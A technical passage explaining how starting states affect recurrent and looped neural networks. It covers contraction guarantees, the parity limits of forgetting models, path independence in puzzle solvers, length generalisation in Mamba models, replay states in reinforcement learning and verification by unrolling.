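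Despite the network's name, its guarantee covers only zero input. Take a single unit whose forget gate is almost closed, whose input gate is $\sigma(10h_{t-1} - 5)$, and whose input is constant and strong enough to make $\tanh(Wx_t)$ almost 1. The update is then approximately

$$h_t = \sigma(10h_{t-1} - 5),$$

which has stable fixed points near 0.007 and 0.993. A run from 0.4 goes to the lower one and a run from 0.6 to the higher one, and they stay there as long as the input lasts. The starting state can thus matter indefinitely in a chaos-free network, because the previous state controls the gates.

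### Contraction under any input

A recurrent equilibrium network contracts whatever inputs it receives. Revay and colleagues combine a linear update with a nonlinear part $w_t$:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h$$

$$w_t = \phi(C_1 h_{t-1} + D_{11} w_t + D_{12} x_t + b_w)$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function such as tanh. Because $w_t$ appears on both sides of the second equation, the network has to solve for it at every step, and the solution is the equilibrium in the design's name. There could be several solutions. For example, a single unit with $D_{11} = 2$ and everything else zero has to solve $w = \tanh(2w)$, which has the three solutions from earlier. A condition on $D_{11}$ ensures that there is only one solution, and for a single unit that condition is $D_{11} < 1$. Designers can also make $D_{11}$ strictly lower triangular, so that each entry of $w_t$ depends only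 on the entries before it and the network can compute them in order. In the experience of Revay and colleagues, this simpler version often works about as well.

The contraction condition requires a certain matrix built from the weights to be positive definite. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives this matrix and notes that the condition also ensures a single solution for $w_t$. Enforcing such a condition throughout training takes a lot of computation for large networks. Revay and colleagues avoid this problem by training unrestricted numbers and computing the weights from them with a formula that always produces weights meeting the condition.

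For example, to keep a single tanh unit's self-weight $a$ between −0.99 and 0.99, a designer can train an unconstrained parameter $v$ and set $a = 0.99\tanh(v)$. The unit then contracts throughout training, whatever value gradient descent gives $v$.

The resulting class of models includes all stable linear systems, all feedforward networks, and every set of contracting recurrent networks known at the time. One use is state estimation, in which a model infers the condition of a machine or physical process from measurements. The model must start with a guess, and contraction ensures that the effect of a bad guess fades. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the design to aircraft control.

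Contraction compares only runs with the same inputs, however, so it can't rule out opposite answers when a controller runs in a closed loop, where inputs can differ between runs. Recurrent equilibrium networks can also come with a guarantee that the total difference between two output sequences is at most a chosen multiple $\gamma$ of the total difference between their input sequences. An output that jumps from −1 to +1 at a threshold, as in the earlier loop that read back the sign of its own state, can't satisfy this limit.

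### What forgetting costs

In a contracting model, the effect of early inputs fades at the same rate as the effect of the starting state. This limits what the model can compute. The parity of a string of binary digits, for example, depends on the first digit however long the string becomes.

Suppose a contracting model reports parity, and two runs start in the same state. One reads a 0 and the other a 1, and then both read the same $n$ digits. Their states are some distance $d$ apart after the first digit and at most $K\alpha^n d$ apart after $n$ more, but the correct answers remain opposite throughout.

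Let $s$ be the score for "odd" minus the score for "even". Assume that a change in the state changes $s$ by at most $L$ times as much, and that the model always decides by a margin of at least $m$. In one run $s$ must be at least $m$ and in the other at most $-m$, so the two values must differ by at least $2m$. This is possible only while

$$2m \le L K \alpha^n d.$$

The left side is fixed, and the right side shrinks towards zero as the string grows. Solving for $n$ gives the longest string the model could handle after the first digit:

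$$n \le \frac{\ln(LKd/2m)}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

If $LKd/2m$ is 10, the limit is 21 digits at a rate of 0.9 and 229 at 0.99. Making that ratio a thousand times larger, for example by shrinking the margin, raises the limits only to 87 and 916. A contracting model with a fixed margin therefore cannot compute parity for strings of unlimited length.

The proof needs the fixed margin. In exact arithmetic, the update $h_t = 0.1h_{t-1} + x_t$ contracts quickly, yet its state still records every input. After the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1, the state is 1.101, which lists the inputs from newest to oldest. The first input contributes only 0.001 to that state, and after ten more inputs it would contribute $10^{-13}$. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, so rounding would erase that contribution long before then.

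The same argument applies to any task in which an early input alone determines a much later answer. Long memory therefore requires avoiding strong contraction, but designers can still limit how fast differences grow. In *Coupled Oscillatory Recurrent Neural Network (CORNN)*, Rusch and Mishra (2020) built a network from the equations of coupled, damped oscillators. They prove bounds on its state and say that these rule out chaos. For suitably small weights, one step of size $\Delta t$ enlarges a small difference by a factor of at most $1 + 3\Delta t$. Their analysis covers a total time of 1, or $1/\Delta t$ steps, so the total growth is at most $e^3$, about 20-fold.

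This network can retain information for a long time. Rusch and Mishra tested it on long lists of random numbers with two numbers marked, one in each half. The network had to add the two marked numbers. It quickly learned to do this even with lists of 5,000 numbers, whereas a tanh network given lists of 500 did no better than guessing the same value every time.

### Looping over one input

Some models apply their update many times to a single input, such as a complete maze or string of digits. If every update receives the whole input again, the state doesn't have to store it. The effect of the starting state can then fade without the model losing information about the input.

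Returning to parity, suppose a model holds one bit for each position in the string. At each loop it sets every bit to the exclusive-or of the input digit at that position and the previous loop's bit one place to the left. The first position has no bit to its left, so the model uses 0 instead. The table shows two runs on the input 1011, whose running parity is 1101.

| Loop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
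|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0000 | 1011 | 1110 | 1100 | 1101 | 1101 |
| Second run | 1111 | 1100 | 1101 | 1101 | 1101 | 1101 |

Whatever the starting state, the first bit is correct after one loop, the second after two, and so on. A string of $n$ digits needs at most $n$ loops, so longer strings can require more computation. This is consistent with the proof above, which concerned models that read each digit only once.

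*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a computation path independent if it ends in the same behaviour from every starting state. That behaviour may be a fixed point or a repeating cycle. For example, repeatedly applying the rule $z \to (z+1)/2$ is path independent because the result approaches 1 whatever value $z$ starts at. The rule $z \to z+1$ isn't path independent, since its result depends on the starting value and on the number of times the rule is applied.

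Path independence is only useful if the input enters at every loop. If the model received the input only in the starting state, its final output could not depend on the input. Anil and colleagues also require the same weights at every loop, because otherwise the computation could not continue beyond the trained number of layers.

To measure path independence, they devised the asymptotic alignment score. With two inputs, A and B, the procedure works as follows:

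1. Run the model on each input from its usual starting state, often all zeros, and record the end states $z_A$ and $z_B$.
2. Run it on A again, this time starting from $z_B$, and on B starting from $z_A$. Record the new end states $z'_A$ and $z'_B$.
3. Average the cosine similarity of $z_A$ with $z'_A$ and of $z_B$ with $z'_B$.

A score of 1 means each pair of end states points in exactly the same direction. Restarting from another input's end state is a demanding test because the model begins in a state that already encodes a different answer. The test needs only one extra run per input, but it covers few starting states and could miss a second basin of attraction.

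Anil and colleagues therefore also searched for starting states that would move a network's result as far as possible from the original. They trained the networks on 9×9 mazes and 32-digit parity strings, then ran this attack on 13×13 mazes and 64-digit strings. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Task | Score | Accuracy | Score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.32 | 87.12 | 0.09 | 0 |
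| Maze | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Parity | 0.62 | 66.66 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Parity | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 |

The first maze network solved 87% of its mazes from the usual starting state, but none of the same mazes from the hostile starting states. For the networks with high scores, the search found no hostile starting states. This makes a second basin less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Training for path independence

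Across many parity and maze networks, those with higher alignment scores were also more accurate when run for enough loops. Networks with low scores got worse when run for longer than in training, even on problems of the training size. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 parity networks using three methods. The first method started half of the examples in each batch from random noise and the rest from zeros. The second varied the number of loops at random. The third penalised networks for reaching similar end states from different starts.

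The first two changes, random starts and random loop counts, raised both the alignment scores and accuracy, including on strings longer than those in training. These changes might improve a network for other reasons, but the penalty lowered both measures, which makes it more plausible that path independence itself improves accuracy.

Random starts also helped networks that ran for too few loops in training. Some ran for only five and performed poorly at that length, but they converged and answered perfectly when given many more loops at test time.

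A model can be path independent even if its state never stops changing. Anil and colleagues describe a maze network that entered one cycle when they repeated its update and a different cycle when they used a numerical equation solver. It solved about 99.98% of the mazes either way. A test that waited for its state to stop changing would never have finished, but a comparison of its answers would have shown no problem.

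On individual problems, too, the parity networks trained with random starts tended to have higher alignment scores when their answers were correct, so a low score could flag a doubtful answer when the right one is unknown. But a high score doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because a model that gives the same wrong answer from every start is also perfectly path independent.

### Puzzle solvers with rival answers

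The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a small model for solving puzzles, updates its state in a loop and can stop when it has a plausible solution. The justification for its training method assumes that further loops leave the state unchanged once the model reaches the right answer. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, objects that the fixed-point theorems behind this justification are "not perfectly applicable".

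Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption that HRM keeps a correct answer once it has found one. It did so on very hard Sudokus like those in its training set. On very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, it remained stable only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it filled in the row correctly and then changed it to a wrong answer, and it failed completely on some puzzles with one empty cell. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

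HRM also has false fixed points, where its state settles on a wrong solution. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu varied the starting state across a plane that contained both a correct fixed point and a false one. Starting states nearer the correct one reached the solution in one or two passes through the network. Those nearer the false one stayed there for many passes or permanently, and a clear boundary separated the two regions. The false solution broke few Sudoku rules, but to get from it to the correct one, the network would have had to pass through states that broke slightly more.

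In normal use HRM always starts from the same state, so repeating a puzzle doesn't produce the rival answer. Renaming the digits can produce it, because the renamed puzzle is equivalent but is a new input to the model. A majority vote that included nine renamed versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons, since it tends to settle at the first fixed point it reaches. The map of starting states supports that description for one puzzle, and they report similar competition in every puzzle that HRM solved only after a long delay.

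In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tried to enlarge the basins of the correct answers. They trained a Tiny Recursive Model from random starting states, then also added a little noise at each loop. The table gives accuracy after 16 loops on hard Sudokus and on mazes with a single shortest path. The gap, their measure of path dependence, is the average difference in accuracy between one random start and 128. They measured the Sudoku gap on a separate set, Sudoku-Lite. All values are percentages.

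| Training | Sudoku accuracy | Maze accuracy | Sudoku gap | Maze gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 44.9 | 3.58 | 28.60 |
| Random starts | 86.0 | 68.6 | 0.10 | 3.73 |
| Random starts and noise | 86.4 | 82.2 | 0.13 | 1.33 |

The improvement on mazes is large. The tiny Sudoku gaps are harder to interpret, because different starts still led to different answers. With 64 loops, the final model solved 93.0% of Sudokus from one start. When it ran from 128 starts and kept the run whose state had changed least over the last few loops, it solved 99.8%, so some starts must have succeeded where others failed. The gaps are tiny either because successful starts are rare on the puzzles that need extra starts, or because the gaps compare average accuracies, which can match even when two starts solve different puzzles.

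Choosing the most settled run worked only after this training. In the ordinary Tiny Recursive Model, a run could settle firmly on a wrong answer, and a majority vote sometimes worked better. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) proposes a variant that enforces convergence to a stable state, but a model can reliably converge to a wrong answer.

Random starts can do harm when a problem has several correct answers. In an older maze dataset, some mazes have more than one shortest path, but the training data marks only one as right. Huang, Geng and Kolter found that models trained on it developed several weak attractors, that extra loops did not help, and that random starts and noise made results worse. They built the single-path dataset to avoid this.

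### Looped language models

Looped language models pass each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next one. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters (*Rotate the Loop*, 2026), starts the loop from random noise and adds the input again at every pass. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which uses the same design, says this encourages the model to find a fixed point that depends on the input instead of memorising a number of loops. The Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, use the input only at the first pass (*Solve the Loop*, 2026). By Anil and colleagues' argument, they can't be path independent without forgetting the input.

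*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huginn's states approach fixed points while Ouro's do not. A looped model normally stores separate attention cache entries for every loop, but if its states have settled, the entries from the last loop should work for all of them. Using only those entries barely changed Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems, while Ouro's collapsed.

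Training affects whether a model settles. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when the training signal had passed back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had passed through only the last two. A model trained through all five loops can learn to reach the right state at the fifth loop and then move past it.

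Even in Huginn, tokens settle after different numbers of loops, with little relation to their position in the text. The test counts a token as settled once each further loop changes its state by less than 2%. This measures how fast the state is changing, not how far it is from its final value. After a 2% change, the state can move at most another 2% if each change is half as large as the one before, but nearly 200% if each is 99% as large. The test also doesn't show where a run from a different starting state would have ended.

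Huang, Shi and colleagues prove that all starting states in a given set lead to the same fixed point if the update contracts on that set and the cache entries for earlier tokens converge. The theorem can be applied to a trained model only if someone has shown that the model's update contracts.

If a model starts from noise and its loops don't fully remove the effect of that noise, the same prompt could also give different outputs for this reason, even at temperature zero. If each loop multiplied the difference between two starting states by 0.8, about a third of the difference would remain after five loops and less than a thousandth after 32. Fixing the random seed would make the output repeatable, but the output would still depend just as much on the starting state.

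It isn't clear that language models benefit from random starts. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared them with a direct, non-random start on ten benchmarks. Random starts improved two scores by more than a point and lowered four by more than a point, including those for general knowledge, mathematics and programming. However, these tests didn't measure whether different starts led to the same result, or what happened when the models ran for more loops than in training.

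## What happens when a model reaches states it never met in training?

Developers usually start a recurrent language model from a zero state and train it on sequences of a fixed length, often a few thousand tokens. Training therefore improves the model's outputs only for states that sequences of this length produce. A longer text can produce other states, and the model may then make poor predictions about a passage that it would predict well without the preceding text.

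This can happen even in a stable layer. Suppose one entry of the state keeps a fraction $a$ of its value at each token and receives a constant input of 1. Starting from zero, its value after $t$ tokens is

$$h_t = \frac{1 - a^t}{1 - a}.$$

With $a = 0.99$, the entry levels off at 100 within a few hundred tokens, so training sequences of 2,048 tokens cover its whole range. With $a = 0.9999$, it reaches 1,852 after 2,048 tokens, 5,592 after 8,192, and eventually 10,000. Its Lyapunov exponent is negative, so the effect of its starting state does fade, but only over tens of thousands of tokens. The rest of the network was trained on values up to 1,852 and, on long enough sequences, receives values more than five times as large.

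### Perplexity beyond the training length

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity at each position in a text. If a model can use a growing context, its perplexity should fall or stay level as it reads. They say that a model generalises to a longer length if its perplexity at later positions never rises above the best value it reached within the training length. The official Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, failed this test because their perplexity climbed beyond that length. Models using gated linear attention, a relative of Mamba, did the same after training on sequences of 512 tokens.

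Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also trained models from scratch. Training on longer sequences helped the models handle texts longer than those they were trained on, and larger models needed longer training sequences. More training on short sequences made the models worse at this. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, handled longer texts at first and began to fail only after about 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the amount that a standard rule recommends for its size. This looks like overfitting to the states that occur early in a text.

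In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the standard deviation of the state nearly doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. A few heads (parallel parts of a layer) caused this growth, while most stayed steady. Similarly, only the slow entry in the example above leaves its range.

*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a larger Mamba-2 (1.3 billion parameters) on mathematical texts (ProofPile) and books (PG19). The table gives the largest state norm, a measure of the state's overall size, for texts of different lengths.

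| Tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofPile | 131 | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,131 | 1,158 |
| PG19 | 159 | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,202 | 1,243 |

On these texts, the state's norm grows six- to eightfold between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, then levels off at a size it never reached during the first 2,000 tokens.

### Effective Remembrance

A model could avoid trouble on long texts by relying only on the most recent 2,048 tokens, since it handles texts of that length well. To find out how much older tokens affect its predictions, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu devised a measure called Effective Remembrance. They run the model on a whole text, from token 0 to token $T$, and then again from a zero state on only the part from token $t$ onwards. Each run gives a probability $q$ for every possible next token $v$, and the measure is half the sum of the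 differences:

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v \bigl| q(v \mid x_0, \ldots, x_T) - q(v \mid x_t, \ldots, x_T) \bigr|.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 given the full text, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 given only the recent part, the result is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The value ranges from 0, when the removed tokens made no difference, to 1, when the two runs have no plausible next token in common.

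At $T = 8{,}192$, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 had high values even for small $t$, meaning that removing only the opening strongly changed its predictions. In ordinary text, removing a few tokens from thousands of tokens back should rarely matter. Both runs processed the same thousands of tokens after the opening and differed only in their state at the start of those tokens. Both were also much longer than the training sequences, so the difference can't be due to one of them being short.

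A high value for a distant token can be appropriate. If a story names the murderer on its first page and the model has to predict the name on the last, its prediction should depend heavily on the first page. But high average values for distant tokens across ordinary text, together with rising perplexity, suggest that old material is interfering with the model's use of recent material.

### Training from other starting states

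Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's explanation is the unexplored states hypothesis. It holds that models fail on long texts because they have trained on only some of the states that a long run would reach, and have overfitted to those. If so, training a model from more realistic starting states should help even if the training sequences stay short. They gave the official Mamba-2 models 100 more training steps, using four kinds of starting state:

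- **Random noise:** every entry is an independent draw from the same normal distribution.
- **Fitted noise:** the draws are still independent, but their mean and variance match the final states of training sequences, separately for each head in each layer.
- **State passing:** the run starts from the final state of an unrelated sequence in the previous batch, or from zero 10% of the time.
- **Truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT):** the software cuts a long text into chunks and starts each one from the final state of the chunk before, but the training signal does not cross between chunks.

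They then tested the models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state | 370M parameters | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slightly better | failed | failed |
| Fitted noise | much better | much better | failed |
| State passing | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| TBTT | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |

Starting states closer to real ones gave better results. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that fitted noise fails in the largest model because the entries of that model's real states depend on one another, while the noise is drawn independently for each entry.

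Training with state passing for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, extended Mamba-2's working length from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. Mamba-1 needed 1,000 steps. At test time, the models still started from a zero state. Starting them from noise instead made their predictions of the first tokens considerably worse.

A model could keep its perplexity steady on long texts by learning to ignore everything older than 2,048 tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu added tasks that depend on older information. In one, the model has to find a five-digit passkey in long filler text. A 780-million-parameter Mamba-2, fine-tuned on 2,048-token examples with fitted noise, found it every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. State passing and TBTT also improved answers to questions about facts scattered through texts up to that length.

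Exact copying improved less. Small Mamba-2 models learned to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens and were then tested on strings of 300. State passing raised the proportion of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

### What the extra training changes

The four-way comparison is stronger evidence about the cause than the growth in state norms, because Buitrago Ruiz and Gu changed the starting states and the failure disappeared. But state passing could work by training the model to make good predictions from states that used to be unfamiliar, or by changing its update so that long texts no longer lead to such states.

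At least some of the second effect occurred. After state passing, the standard deviation of the 130-million-parameter model's state hardly changed beyond 2,048 tokens. The state was larger than the original model's at almost every position, so a large state is not harmful in itself. Retraining only the output function would show how much the first effect contributes.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that training on long sequences is not always necessary. State passing is closer to long-sequence training than its 2,048-token sequences suggest, because the state passed on from one sequence may already carry the effects of many earlier ones. With a 10% chance of a reset to zero each time, after at least $k$ training steps the probability that a starting state has come through at least $k$ sequences since the last reset is $0.9^k$. For 16 sequences, or about 33,000 tokens, this is 19%. The model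 is therefore trained on states from long runs, although the text behind them comes from unrelated documents. Fitted noise is better evidence for their conclusion, because it helped the two smaller models without any such chain of text.

### A memory too large for its training

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead argue that the models never learn to forget. They tested Mamba-2 models trained on 8,000 tokens at a time. All but the smallest found a passkey almost perfectly in texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was very recent. If the models had only been losing old information, they would still have found recent passkeys, so the old information must have been interfering with recall.

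Chen and colleagues plotted eight heads from one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, and three of them kept over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. When a layer retrieves one item, every other stored item that overlaps with the query adds an error. Suppose the correct answer has size 1 and each other item adds a random error of 0.005. The typical total error is 0.45 after 8,000 items, which may be tolerable, but after 64,000 items it is 1.3, which is larger than the answer.

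According to Chen and colleagues, recurrent models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on because their state is too large for the training length. Training on 8,000-token texts doesn't teach a model what to discard if its state can store everything in them. They found that the training length needed for a model to learn to forget grows linearly with the size of its state. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss on million-token texts never exceeded twice its maximum loss within the training length.

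Changing how the model updates its state also reduced the failure without any training. Multiplying the fraction of the state kept at each token by 0.9999, and the strength of each new entry by 0.75, lowered the loss on long texts. These changes made predictions on short texts worse because the model stored new information more weakly.

This explanation has much in common with the unexplored states hypothesis. Both fit the findings that larger models need longer training sequences and that further training on short ones does harm. State passing doesn't distinguish between them either, because it starts the model with an already crowded memory, which could teach it to forget. Effective Remembrance did fall after state passing, especially for distant tokens. Forced forgetting also fits both explanations, since it reduces interference and keeps the state smaller. The unexplored states are probably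 often overloaded, in which case Chen and colleagues have identified what is wrong with them.

Lu and colleagues instead blame the fixed matrix $A$, which helps set the multiplier that shrinks each part of a Mamba state at every step. Multipliers very close to 1 produce very large states on long texts, while very small ones make parts of the state vanish. They rescale $A$ in a trained model to bring the extremes closer together, and report that this works in settings where adjusting the step size $\Delta_t$ fails. The theory explains why some states grow so much past the training length, but not why that growth is harmful. Models trained with state passing have even larger states and still do well.

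### A test on tables

In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) tried state passing on a different kind of data, tables. Their models read rows with known labels and then predict the labels of new rows. They trained small models (12.5 million parameters) on tables of at most 1,000 rows. All the recurrent designs got worse beyond two to four times that length.

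State passing reduced the problem for gated linear attention but lowered DeltaNet's performance overall. This is a partial replication at best, and it suggests that whether state passing helps depends on the update rule. The models were tiny and their data weren't text, so we can't infer much about whether state passing would help a large language model built on DeltaNet.

Schnurr and colleagues then checked whether DeltaNet's state was too small. They froze the trained weights and used gradient descent to search for a state that fitted 128,000 rows. With that state, DeltaNet predicted new labels better than a comparable transformer. The state was therefore large enough in their setting, but DeltaNet's own updates did not reach the values that gradient descent found. This result does not refute Chen and colleagues, who argue that the state is too large for the training length.

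Performance still declined in models trained with the state rescaled to a fixed norm, so the state's size alone does not explain the decline. In a simpler linear-attention model, the state's direction kept drifting from its direction at row 1,000, most in the deeper layers, and accuracy fell as it drifted.

DeltaNet also had a problem with its writing strength $\beta_t$, the fraction of each error that it corrects. Suppose the value stored for a key should be the average of many noisy observations. With a constant $\beta = 0.1$, each new row replaces a tenth of the stored value, so the result is only about as precise as an average of 19 rows, however many the model reads. The corrections must therefore shrink as the table grows. DeltaNet had learned to shrink them over the 1,000 rows of training, but its deepest layers did not shrink them enough beyond row 1,000.

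Schnurr and colleagues multiplied $\beta_t$ by $256/(t + 256)$, which is 0.20 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. With this change, DeltaNet kept improving beyond the training length and declined only slightly on very long tables. The schedule suits a table because the order of its rows carries no information. In a conversation, it would make the model increasingly slow to incorporate corrections.

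### Failures that begin late or have other causes

A model can go well beyond its training length before it fails. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) describes small recurrent networks that learned to keep a running sum of digits modulo 10. The training sequences had 5 to 20 digits, and the test sequences had two million. Six of ten networks, identical except for their random seeds, made no mistakes. Another network's accuracy fell to 67.6% at about 2,700 digits and stayed there, so a test at 2,000 digits, 100 times the longest training length, would have missed the drop. The networks that failed applied a consistent wrong rule instead of making scattered errors.

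Looped transformers can fail similarly on long computations. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that, in models following chains of linked facts, repeated updates degrade the intermediate results that later steps need. Further loops do not reliably repair these results, so errors are more likely to arise and persist in longer chains.

Other problems with long texts may be unrelated to unfamiliar states. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on finding the phone number for a given name in a list. The name came before the list, so in principle the models had to store only one number. Their accuracy still fell as the list grew. Placing a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

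Accuracy was lower without the marker because the relevant information reached the gates that control storage too late. Without the marker, a digit's representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the digit belonged to the requested entry, compared with one or two layers with it. The gates reflected this only several layers later, after some of the layers that mattered most had already updated their states. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level without the marker. Varied starting states would not obviously fix this problem, because the delay occurs whatever the starting state.

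Le Mercier and colleagues (2026) found that short passages of text can also erase information already stored in the state of Mamba models.

### Outdated states in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the choice of starting hidden state can distort training. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they repeatedly draw short sequences. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) describes R2D2, an agent of this kind built around an LSTM. At each step, the network estimates the value of every possible action, which is the future reward the action should bring. Most replayed sequences begin in the middle of a game, so the designers had to decide which hidden state to start them from.

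Starting the recurrent state at zero removes the network's memory of earlier play. Suppose an agent picks up a key and later reaches a locked door, and the screen doesn't show whether it has the key. Opening the door earns a reward of 10 with the key and 0 without it. If a replayed sequence begins after the agent picked up the key, a network starting from zero may estimate the value of opening the door as near 0, although the recorded reward is 10. Training then raises the value of opening the door for a recurrent state that has no record of the key.

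Saving the hidden state along with the experience avoids this loss, but the saved state becomes outdated as the network's weights change, because the new weights may represent the same history differently. For example, if a positive number in one unit used to mean "has the key" and a negative number means it now, the current network will misread the old state.

To measure these effects, Kapturowski and colleagues compared the values that the current network gives for the same point in a game from two different states:

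$$\Delta Q = \frac{\lVert q(\hat{h}_{t+i}; \hat\theta) - q(h_{t+i}; \hat\theta) \rVert}{\bigl| \max_{a,j} q(\hat{h}_{t+j}; \hat\theta)_a \bigr|}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the network's current weights, $q$ is its list of action values, $h$ is the state saved during play, and $\hat{h}$ is the state reached in replay. Dividing by the largest value in the replayed sequence makes different games comparable. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 4 from the replayed state and 7 and 8 from the saved one, and 10 is the largest value in the sequence. The differences are 3 and −4, which have a Euclidean norm of 5, so $\Delta Q = 5/10 = 0.5$. The first action has the higher value from the replayed state, and the second has the higher value from the saved one.

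The measure can miss errors caused by outdated states, because its reference states are themselves outdated. A replay that starts from the saved state has a discrepancy of exactly zero at its first step, however old that state is. Comparisons at the end of a sequence are more informative.

Kapturowski and colleagues compared zero and saved starting states on 80-step sequences from several three-dimensional game levels. They tested both with and without a burn-in, in which the network first reads another 20 or 40 steps to rebuild its state but does not learn from them. Zero starts gave the largest discrepancies. These shrank by the end of the sequence, as the network recovered from its unusual start, but remained larger than with saved states. Burn-in after a zero start mainly helped at the beginning of the sequence. Saved states helped more, and combining them with burn-in gave the smallest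 discrepancies at the end and the most reliable gains in game scores.

Burn-in only partly corrects the state if the network forgets slowly. A difference in state that shrinks by 1% at each step is still at 67% of its original size after 40 steps. Burn-in also cannot recover information from before it began, such as the fact that the agent picked up a key. It still improved scores when the state started at zero, probably because it kept the network from learning from its very inaccurate first estimates.

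The complete R2D2 agent quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games and exceeded human-level performance on 52 of them. That result reflects the whole design, including distributed training, so the comparison of starting states is better evidence of how much the hidden state matters.

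## What can be proved about a recurrent model?

Tests check only the runs that someone tries, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many runs at once. The usual claim about a recurrent model is that, for every starting state $h_0$ in a set $H_0$ and every sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ of inputs from a permitted set $X$, the outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ over those $T$ steps all have a given property. For a controller, the property might be that the steering angle stays below 10 degrees. A much stronger claim is that the property holds for every $T$, and so for all time.

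The tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 shows the difference. Its state starts at +0.957, its output is "yes" while the state is positive, and its inputs can be anything between −0.6 and 0.6. A higher state or input always gives a higher next state, so an input of −0.6 at every step gives the lowest state. As we saw earlier, the twelfth such input makes the state negative, so the claim that the output stays "yes" is true for $T = 11$ and false for $T = 12$. If the inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the claim is true for every $T$.

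The choice of starting states $H_0$ matters as much as the number of steps $T$. Many published proofs fix the starting state at zero, so they cover a model that has just been reset but not one that has been running for an hour. If $H_0$ contains every reachable state, even a one-step proof holds for all time, because every step of every run begins in $H_0$.

Most work on classifiers proves a narrower claim called local robustness. A classifier is locally robust around a recorded sequence if, from a given starting state, it gives the same answer for every sequence within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the recording at each step. Proving this for 50 recordings does not prove it for any other recording.

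### Unrolling the network

For a fixed number of steps $T$, one can write the network out as $T$ copies of itself, each passing its state to the next. A network of 64 units running for 100 steps becomes an ordinary feed-forward network with 100 layers and 6,400 units, so methods for feed-forward networks apply to it.

If the units are ReLUs, an exact answer is possible in principle. Each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, with an output of 0. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can check the property. But 6,400 units have up to $2^{6400}$ patterns. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), show that a general form of this problem for feed-forward ReLU networks is coNP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that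 none exists.

Most verifiers therefore give up exactness and enclose each nonlinearity between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's input $v$ lies somewhere between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. For every such $v$,

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

With $l = -0.04$ and $u = 0.09$, both lines have a slope of 0.69 and the upper one is 0.028 above the lower. If $v$ is 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but a verifier that uses these lines has to allow for any output from 0 to 0.028. If the range does not include 0, the ReLU is linear there and the enclosure is exact. For tanh, similar lines fit the curve less closely as the range gets wider.

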